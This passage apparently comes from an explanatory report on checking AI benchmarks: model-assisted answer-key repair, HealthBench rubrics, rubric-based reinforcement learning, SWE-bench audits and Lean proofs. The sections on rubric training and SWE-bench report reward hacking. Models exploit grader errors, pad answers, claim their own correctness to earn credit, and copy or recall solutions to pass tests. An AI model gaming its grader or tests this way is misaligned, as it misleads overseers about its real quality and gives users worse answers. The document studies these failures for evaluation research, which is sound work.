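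It is unclear how much of the rise in FrontierMath scores came from the corrections. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35 per cent to 72.5 per cent on Tier 4, and attributes most of this to the corrected problems. That would be a rise from 17 of the 48 private problems to about 30 of the remaining 41. But Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in the tier. For the corrections to explain the rise, the model would have had to fail all 12 before the correction and solve all 12 afterwards. Differences in how the two tests were run probably explain part of the gain.

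### When models check the experts

In both projects, models helped check the answers to tests that developers use to measure models. The main danger is that models and answer keys can share the same mistake, which a review that looks for disagreement will never flag. If a benchmark has 100 wrong keys and the models repeat the error in 10 of them, the review can find at most 90, and the other 10 will still give models credit for wrong answers.

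Models can also influence the people who are supposed to correct them. Like Skywork AI's labellers, a specialist with little time may accept a model's verdict. If this happens often, the new answer keys will move towards the models' answers and scores will rise, whether or not the keys are better.

Zhai and colleagues tried to guard against this. They treated the models' results as clues and didn't accept agreement between models as proof that an answer was correct. When strong models all failed a question, experts might re-examine it because of that, but the failure didn't decide the outcome. The two repair teams worked independently, and most of their members had a master's degree or doctorate. Reviewers with doctoral-level expertise examined complex or disputed cases. Because there was an "uncertain" category, nobody had to approve a doubtful repair to complete the set.

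It isn't clear how much of the final judgement was human. According to the main text, experts inside the project made the final decision on each repair. But the appendix includes instructions for a language model to act as "final adjudicator" and choose one of three proposed repairs or none. The model may have made only a recommendation, which an expert then reviewed. Zhai and colleagues don't report how often the experts overruled the models, or how often the two human teams proposed the same answer, so readers can't tell how much the human check changed.

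Alibaba also has a commercial interest in the results, since it develops the Qwen models. The scores show no obvious favouritism. Qwen3-Max gained 34 points on the repaired items, about the middle of the range, and didn't move up the ranking. The original and repaired questions are public, so other specialists can check the changes.

FrontierMath raises a different concern because OpenAI paid for its development. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had access to all 290 private problems in the lower tiers and the solutions to 237 of them, and to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. A model that had learned these solutions could reproduce the incorrect ones, so a review that looks for errors where a model's answers disagree with the answer key could miss them.

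The scores from before the correction don't show that this happened. In the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small enough that a modest advantage could have gone undetected.

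Models are still worth using in this work because their error reports can include a specific reason, such as a missing condition or a small case that contradicts the answer key. An expert can check that reason without trusting the model, often much faster than she could solve the whole problem. A verdict of "incorrect" without a reason is more dangerous because she has nothing to check.

The formula for the selection effect shows that a model's disagreement with a key is better evidence of an error when the model solves more of the sound questions. Suppose again that 5 per cent of keys are wrong. A model that solves only 2 per cent of sound questions will disagree with almost every key, and about 5 per cent of the keys it disagrees with will be wrong, as in the whole set. If it solves 80 per cent, about 21 per cent of those keys will be wrong, so an expert who checks only them will find errors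 four times as often. Digital Applied reports that the models tested at FrontierMath's launch in 2024 solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI could therefore learn almost nothing from those models' failures about which keys were wrong.

A blind test would show whether the corrected keys are right or have only moved closer to the models' answers. Researchers could give random items from both the accepted and repaired groups to specialists who have seen neither the key nor any model's answer. For HLE, about 100 items would be enough to distinguish a 5 per cent error rate from a 20 per cent one, provided that other specialists resolved any disagreements between the solvers and the key. Testing FrontierMath this way would take far more time, since some of its problems would take a specialist days.

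## Expert-written rubrics for tasks without a single right answer

Stored reference answers work for numbers and mathematical expressions, as in FrontierMath, but not for a diagnosis, a legal memo or an essay. Two doctors can give equally good advice in different words, and two lawyers can write sound memos that reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. A single verdict of right or wrong would also hide partial success, such as a correct diagnosis followed by an unsafe dose. Financial analyses and advertising copy also lack an objective test, and 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write standards to use instead.

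### How a rubric produces a score

An expert lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain and what it should avoid. Each item, called a criterion, has a point value, which is negative for mistakes. A grader, usually a language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

Suppose a mother writes that her six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C, and a paediatrician writes this rubric:

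| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells her to have a doctor examine the baby today | +5 |
| Asks whether the baby is feeding and breathing normally | +3 |
| Recommends ibuprofen, which is unsuitable for such a young baby | −4 |

The score is the points earned as a share of the positive points available:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of positive points}}$$

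Answer A sends the mother to a doctor but also recommends ibuprofen. It meets the first and third criteria, so it earns 5 − 4 = 1 of 8 possible points, or 12.5 per cent. Answer B contains only questions about feeding and breathing. It earns 3 of 8 points, or 37.5 per cent, and ranks above A even though it never mentions a doctor.

If the paediatrician had set the penalty for ibuprofen at −1, A would earn 4 points and rank first, as it would with any penalty smaller than 2 points. The grader's decisions on the three criteria would not change, so a grader can apply every criterion correctly and still put the worse answer first.

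### How physicians built HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and these physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 realistic health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

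Most published checks cover 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across many conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes the subset built on them as containing only highly validated criteria. To test the grading, physicians read models' answers and marked whether each met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Because they marked 77 per cent of criteria as met, they would often have agreed by chance. A rough calculation that corrects for this gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

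OpenAI's grading model, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' judgements. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", and a perfect grader scores 1. A grader that always answered "met" would match 77 per cent of the physicians' judgements but have a macro-F1 of about 0.44. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite OpenAI's finding that agreement ranged from 55 to 75 per cent, both among physicians and between physicians and the model. This range is below the simple match rate of 77.5 per cent, so OpenAI probably used a stricter measure.

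Replacing outlier physicians would hardly have reduced disagreement. The physician's identity explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in judgements, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times higher when the conversation lacked information or contained ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A developer could therefore reduce disagreement slightly by adding the missing information and clarifying the wording, but these problems explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

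These results support using GPT-4.1 in place of an additional physician on the 34 shared criteria. They don't cover the criteria physicians wrote for individual conversations.

### Later corrections and HealthBench Professional

Some of those criteria have faults. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), clinicians reviewed a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench and flagged 67 items. About a third of the problems came from the original criteria, including points with the wrong sign, unfinished sentences, duplicates and contradictions. In one conversation, a 50-year-old asks which screenings to have. Two criteria in the rubric, worth 7 points each, reward listing screenings for other conditions and giving general lifestyle advice, while four others penalise straying from the question. The one-third figure covers only the flagged items, so it is not an error rate for HealthBench as a whole.

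OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a corrected edition. In April 2026 it released a separate benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with 525 tasks from clinicians' own conversations with models. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides, reports that at least three physicians reviewed each task over three phases. OpenAI also added a length penalty of 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses about 6 points.

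OpenAI also asked physicians in the relevant specialty to answer the tasks, with no time limit and full use of the web but no AI tools. Their answers scored 43.7 per cent, compared with 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. The model may have given better advice. But a physician who writes a short, sound answer also loses points for leaving out items that a colleague happened to list in the rubric, and the scores can't separate these two explanations.

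Scores also depend on which model does the grading. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, report that their company's medical system scored 62.7 per cent with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This 3.2-point difference is nearly as large as the 3.7-point lead they report over ChatGPT for Clinicians.

### Training on rubrics

A rubric score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. Models wrote the rubrics from stored reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. One medical rubric awards 5 points for recommending about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate over four hours. That amount comes from the reference answer, so the criterion would be wrong if the reference answer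 were wrong.

In the best version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of using the weighted sum in the formula above. The model trained this way scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained with a simple rating from 1 to 10. It scored only slightly higher than a model whose grader also gave a single rating but could see the reference answer.

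Gunjal and colleagues separated the effects of rubrics and reference answers in a smaller experiment, which used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and another 1,000 for testing:

| What the grader used | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| A single rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the second row, a model wrote the rubric with or without the reference answer. Adding either a rubric or a reference answer raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. Training on the physicians' own rubrics gave 34.8 per cent, slightly less than the best model-written rubrics. This is surprising because physicians also wrote the test's rubrics, which should have favoured training on their criteria. The result doesn't show that expertise is unnecessary, because the best model-written rubrics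 drew on reference answers that stood in for an expert.

These results are weakened by the use of GPT-4o-mini both to supply the reward during training and to grade the HealthBench answers. A model that had learned to produce answers that this grader scores highly would have done well on the test. The method's 7 per cent relative gain in accuracy on GPQA Diamond is better evidence because those questions are multiple choice.

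Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a Scale AI team that includes Gunjal, examined this weakness directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the instruction-tuned version of the same small model on model-written rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. With GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score peaked at 29.3 per cent and then lost a quarter of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 31.6 per cent and was still rising when training ended.

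Other recent work relies on model-written rubrics. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a model turns a set of principles for each medical question into 7 to 20 criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with a verifier for questions with fixed answers worked better than using either alone.

### Weights and missing criteria

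Agreement between graders and experts can't show that the weights are right. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench because physicians set the weights without a transparent reason for ranking one point above another. The weights may matter less in training than the example of the feverish baby suggests. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent. A wrong weight can reverse the order of two answers, but such errors may partly cancel over thousands of prompts, although this helps little if the criterion concerns a rare and dangerous mistake.

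Missing criteria are a larger problem. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took a model's answers to medical questions, including 500 from HealthBench, and had another model insert one error into a copy of each answer. There were 13 kinds of error, such as a wrong dose or a made-up study. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80 per cent of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

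The two versions most often got the same score. Farrow and colleagues gave each pair 1 if the original answer scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the faulty copy scored higher. The average on HealthBench was 0.599, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, a rubric set would average 0.6 if the original won 30 of 100 pairs, the faulty copy won 10 and the other 60 were ties. The average on HealthBench Professional was close to chance, perhaps because its rubrics had only about 2 criteria per question on average, compared with 11 in the HealthBench sample.

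Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics missed most often, although the reviewers had agreed that these were serious. A physician can require an answer to name the right drug, but can't list every wrong dose a model might add. Criteria written for a particular question caught more errors than general ones, but only if they mentioned the fact that had been altered. These errors were planted, and models' natural mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

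### Higher scores without better answers

During training, a model can learn to exploit both the grader's mistakes and gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the grader's mistakes with a panel of three stronger models, which agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical prompts, but with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, such as one that told a patient to stop a drug but not to call a doctor.

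Training with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't compensate for the gaps in the rubric. When the panel used the rubric to compare the medical model's answers before and after this training, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. On a 7-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

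The rubrics probably encouraged this, because 90 per cent of their weight rewarded including something and only 9 per cent rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Answers grew longer and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. The evidence is limited because the panel consisted of models and each set-up had only one training run. Part of the drop also reflects a preference for short answers, but the loss of accuracy is harder to attribute to preference.

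*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result. Rubric training raised the model's score for covering the required content by 5 points and lowered its score for appropriateness by 28. Two grading models that didn't see the rubric preferred the model without rubric training, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. To the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

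Some models also learned to claim that their answers were correct, and *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a grader could give high scores for such claims. On 41 per cent of prompts, all eight answers from one trained model got full marks, so the model could learn nothing more from the rubric on those prompts.

### Remedies

Changing the grader is the simplest remedy, and it helped in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted about one-seventh as many criteria as GPT-4o-mini. When the panel judged overall quality without a rubric, the loss shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even so, the science model won only 38 per cent of these comparisons against its untrained version.

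A developer can also stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write as if it had seen the criteria. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising long after that point, so it didn't indicate when to stop.

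To deal with empty claims of correctness, *OPD Before RL* made the grader quote the text that met each criterion and removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. This stops an answer from earning points without supporting text, but a false statement can still earn them because the grader can quote it.

Other remedies change how the criteria enter the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes a fixed list harder to exploit but can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) grouped criteria by the quality they measure and compared answers on each quality separately, so a quality with many criteria couldn't dominate. They also used overall preferences to find qualities that the rubric had missed. They report that grouping made improvement more stable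 and that using overall preferences generally led to better answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

Farrow and colleagues tested two ways to catch errors the rubrics had missed. The first, adding a criterion for each known type of error, caught 91 per cent of made-up evidence and 62 per cent of treatment errors, but the grader also flagged real studies as made up, especially those published after its training data ended.

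For the second, a program split each answer into separate claims and searched for evidence on each. It found about 78 per cent of the planted errors in 380 pairs where the rubric had given both versions the same score. But it also flagged claims in 55 per cent of the original answers, and nobody has checked how many of those claims were wrong.

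## What software tests and formal proofs establish

Grading an open-ended answer takes judgement, whether the grader is a doctor or a language model. In mathematics and programming, a developer can often use an automatic check instead. A program may compare the final answer with a stored one, run the model's code through a set of tests, or send a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. These checks are easy to repeat, but passing means something different in each case.

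### False accepts and false rejects

A check can run exactly as programmed and still accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones, because correctness depends on the task the developer intended.

Suppose a question asks for a distance in kilometres and the stored answer is 12. A simple program takes the last number in the model's output and compares it with 12. It passes "12 miles", a false accept, and fails "12,000 metres", a false reject. A program that also read the units would avoid both errors.

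Even a perfect comparison checks only the final answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3. A check on final answers would pass the first solution, and a developer who then used the whole solution as a demonstration would teach the model a bad method.

Software tests run the model's program on chosen inputs. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [1, 5, 3] and [2, 9, 4]. One program starts with 0 as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. It passes both tests, but for [−4, −2] it returns 0, which isn't in the list. This is a false accept, and it happens because neither test uses a list of only negative numbers. A false reject could happen if a third test used an empty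 list and required a specific error message that the task never mentioned, because a program with a different but equally clear message would fail.

How far a developer can trust a pass also depends on how often the model is right. Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $a$ the share of wrong outputs that pass, and $r$ the share of right outputs that fail. Then:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{c(1-r)}{c(1-r) + (1-c)a}$$

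Suppose a set of tests passes 5 per cent of wrong outputs and fails 10 per cent of right ones. If half of the model's outputs are correct, about 95 per cent of those that pass are correct. On harder tasks, where only 5 per cent of outputs are correct, the figure falls to 49 per cent, because out of every 1,000 outputs, 45 right ones and about 48 wrong ones would pass. Passing the same tests is therefore much weaker evidence of correctness on hard tasks than on easy ones.

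### How developers screened SWE-bench

Some of the best-documented errors in software tests come from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from problems that programmers had already solved in 12 public Python projects. The model gets the original report of the problem, called an issue, and the code from before the fix. It must write its own fix, which has to pass tests the model never sees. Some of these tests failed on the old code, and others check whether the rest of the software still works.

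The project's programmers wrote many of the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can fail other good fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores a setting called `copy`. To pass, a fix has to show a warning that the setting is out of date, in the exact words the programmers chose after a discussion. The issue doesn't mention a warning, and the model can't read the discussion.

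OpenAI hired 93 developers with experience in Python to screen 1,699 randomly chosen problems. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers then separately reviewed each problem and rated, from 0 to 3, how incomplete the issue was and how likely the tests were to fail a valid solution. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and dropped any problem with a 2 or a 3.

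OpenAI's rule is almost the opposite of NVIDIA's procedure for preference ratings, which kept the three closest ratings and so could remove a lone objection. If each reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one of three independent reviewers notices it is 94 per cent, while the chance that a majority does is only 65 per cent. But OpenAI's rule also removes more sound problems. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound problem in ten, the rule drops 27 per cent of them.

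The reviewers flagged 61.1 per cent of the problems for tests that might fail valid solutions, and 38.3 per cent for incomplete descriptions. OpenAI dropped 68.3 per cent of the problems and released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2 per cent on this set and 16 per cent on the original benchmark. The new set had a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which suggests the screening removed many impossible ones.

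The screening was better suited to finding tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones. Reviewers could comment if the tests were easy to cheat, but neither rating covered whether a wrong solution could pass.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

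The audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One problem involves a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The problem's tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A working fix that uses another name therefore fails before the tests can run.

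In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. In one example from SymPy, an algebra library, the original programmer had fixed three faults in the same function at once, but the problem description covers only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

The 59.4 per cent figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited. It chose problems that o3 often failed, and faulty problems tend to be more common among these. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 per cent of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, few of them are likely to have tests that fail every reasonable solution. They could still have tests that pass wrong solutions, which an audit of failures would miss. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark separately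 and called its overall error rate relatively low.

If the 82 faulty problems were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, not far above the best score at the time. But OpenAI identified 31 problems that GPT-5.2 had solved even though they should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning contained information about the setting from the release notes of Django, the web framework that the problem came from.

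OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised material. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Passing a test with a memorised fix is poor evidence that a model could solve a new problem, even though the code may be good and the test right to accept it. Tests that require a name the description doesn't mention also favour models that have seen the answer.

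### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

An automatic filter scanned the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. In the first group, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This group found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the whole set. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 per cent. The engineers formed their own view before they read the automatic analysis, which reduced the risk that they would follow it.

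The percentages from OpenAI's three reviews are easy to confuse because they refer to different groups of problems:

| Review | Problems reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 chosen at random | 68.3% dropped under a deliberately strict rule |
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 often failed them | At least 59.4% faulty, or at least 16.4% of the whole set |
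| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, chosen by an automatic filter | About 30% of the whole set broken |

The Pro review also covered tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. This was the fault engineers most often chose as the main one for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agent-assisted review, the largest difference between the two groups. This may be because false accepts leave less evidence. When a good fix fails, the error message shows where to look, but to find a test that checks too little, a reviewer has to imagine a bad fix that would pass.

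Scores on SWE-bench Pro confirm that models can pass broken tasks. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, so one model passed about 587 of the 731. If 30 per cent are broken, only about 512 are sound, and the model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. It may have guessed unstated requirements, benefited from weak tests or copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

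### What Lean checks

Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the accepted axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing it looks to a human reader.

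A Lean proof therefore establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions, but not that the statement means what its writer intended. Suppose a developer wants to verify the faulty program that starts with 0 when it looks for the largest number in a list, and asks for a proof that the result is at least as large as every number in the list. The program meets this requirement for every list, because 0 is larger than any negative number, so a model could supply a valid proof. The developer forgot to require that the result also be one of the numbers in the list.

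Lean also allows unfinished proofs. A user can write "sorry" where a step is missing, or add a new axiom that assumes the difficult part. Both are useful while a proof is in progress, but a developer who treats Lean's result as ground truth has to exclude proofs that use either.

### When the formal statement means something else

Many mismatches come from small differences between ordinary mathematics and Lean's definitions. The natural numbers in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one from another must give a natural number. Lean therefore defines 2 − 3 as 0.

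Suppose a problem asks whether any natural number $n$ satisfies $n - 3 = 2n$. In ordinary arithmetic the only solution is −3, which isn't a natural number, so the answer is no. But Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 when the result would be negative, so $n = 0$ makes both sides 0. A model could prove that a solution exists, and Lean would accept the proof. The same definition can make a true statement false. In ordinary arithmetic, $(n - 3) + 3 = n$ for every natural number, but in Lean the left side is 3 when $n$ is 0, so a model's failure to prove the formal version wouldn't be a mistake. The writer could avoid both problems by using integers, which include negative numbers.

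Contradictory assumptions cause a more serious failure. Suppose a problem is about even numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 8, such as 2, 10 and 18, and someone formalizing it writes "divisible by 4" instead of "divisible by 2". No number meets both conditions, since a multiple of 4 leaves a remainder of 0 or 4 when divided by 8. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model can prove that every such number is a perfect square, or that every such number equals 7. Lean accepts both proofs because there is no number for which either claim fails.

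A developer can test for this by looking for one example that meets all the assumptions. The number 10 meets the intended conditions, so they are consistent, but no number meets the mistaken ones. The developer can also ask a model to prove both the conclusion and its opposite from the same assumptions. If Lean accepts both proofs, the assumptions contradict each other. Trying small numbers such as 0 and 1 often exposes the subtraction problem too. These tests can't find a statement that is consistent and true but incomplete, like the requirement for the largest number, so somebody who understands the original problem has to read the formal version.

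### How Epoch AI checks its Erdős problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark in which people check the statements and a program checks the proofs. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected those whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal.

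There was no answer key, so the formal statement had to define success. Fifty of the statements come from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. An automatic system translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom read each translation to confirm it matched the original problem. Epoch AI's benchmark page doesn't give the number of translations he had to correct, which would show how often the automatic system changed a problem's meaning.

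A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of 72 hours and $300. It can submit a proof or a disproof. A program called Comparator, maintained by the organisation that develops Lean, then makes three checks. The submission must prove exactly the trusted statement, so a model can't succeed by changing the problem. The proof must use only permitted axioms. Finally, the kernel must accept the whole proof when Comparator reruns it. The model works in an isolated environment and can't alter Comparator.

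According to Epoch AI, users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which it runs. They also have to trust that the 68 statements express the intended problems. A mismatch matters particularly for disproofs. For example, a conjecture might be about all numbers above 0, while the formal version also includes 0. If the claim fails at 0, a model could disprove the formal version with that one case. Comparator would correctly accept the proof, but Erdős's problem would remain unsolved.

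How people write the statements also affects the score. One problem asks how many colours are needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Epoch AI represents it with three conjectures, one for each number that mathematicians still consider possible. Proving one would also settle the other two, so a single discovery could count as three of the 68.

By 29 October 2026, people or models had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Some solutions came from Epoch AI's own tests, and many came from a large release by OpenAI earlier that month.

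### A verified theorem and an unverified paper

Mathematicians usually read proofs to learn the argument as well as to confirm that the theorem is true. Developers can use written proofs as demonstrations. A model can translate a written proof into Lean, but a successful check establishes only that the Lean version is correct.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a formal proof can differ from the informal proof it is meant to translate. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version of the proof. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 when $x$ is 0, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT replaced this with the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result.

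This would help someone who only wanted to know whether the statement was true, but a developer who stored the original text as a "verified" demonstration would be training on a wrong proof. In another example, ChatGPT received a correct proof and returned a different correct one. Lean's result was right in both cases, but it did not verify the text the user had supplied.

The same question arose when OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that a model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid can break down. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with the Lean proof released alongside it and found places where the two disagreed. One step in the paper limits the size of one function using four extra derivatives of another, which describe how quickly that second function changes. The closest Lean theorem needs five.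 Because it requires more information about the second function, the Lean theorem is weaker and can't confirm the paper's claim. At another step, both the formula and the argument for it were different.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper's written argument still needs the same review as any other proof, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. That task is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in all cases. An expert can still check a particular statement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but by a different route from the paper's. OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

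### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says the company is providing Lean versions of many of the proofs and will add more.

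About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of the 372. For the others, readers have to rely on the written argument. OpenAI's much smaller release two months earlier, 249 pages published on 1 August, had a Lean proof for every one of its ten results, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A reader who trusts Lean can establish whether those ten results are true by checking the formal statements and definitions, without following every argument in the 249 pages.

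The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised another 14. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one withdrawn manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the revisions included repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying assumptions and updating a citation.

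A tired reader can miss a mistake such as a wrong sign, but Lean will catch it if the formal proof uses the same argument as the written one. If one paper relies on another, a faithful Lean version also makes the connection explicit, so an error in the first can't carry over unnoticed into the second. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

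Specialists have to check those results, and their first judgement may change. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics. After feedback from experts, the company considered at least five likely to be correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one attempt OpenAI had been confident in was wrong.

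Lean can't replace these specialists entirely, because a valid proof may repeat a known result or answer a question that interests nobody. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* makes this point about the October manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of them in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

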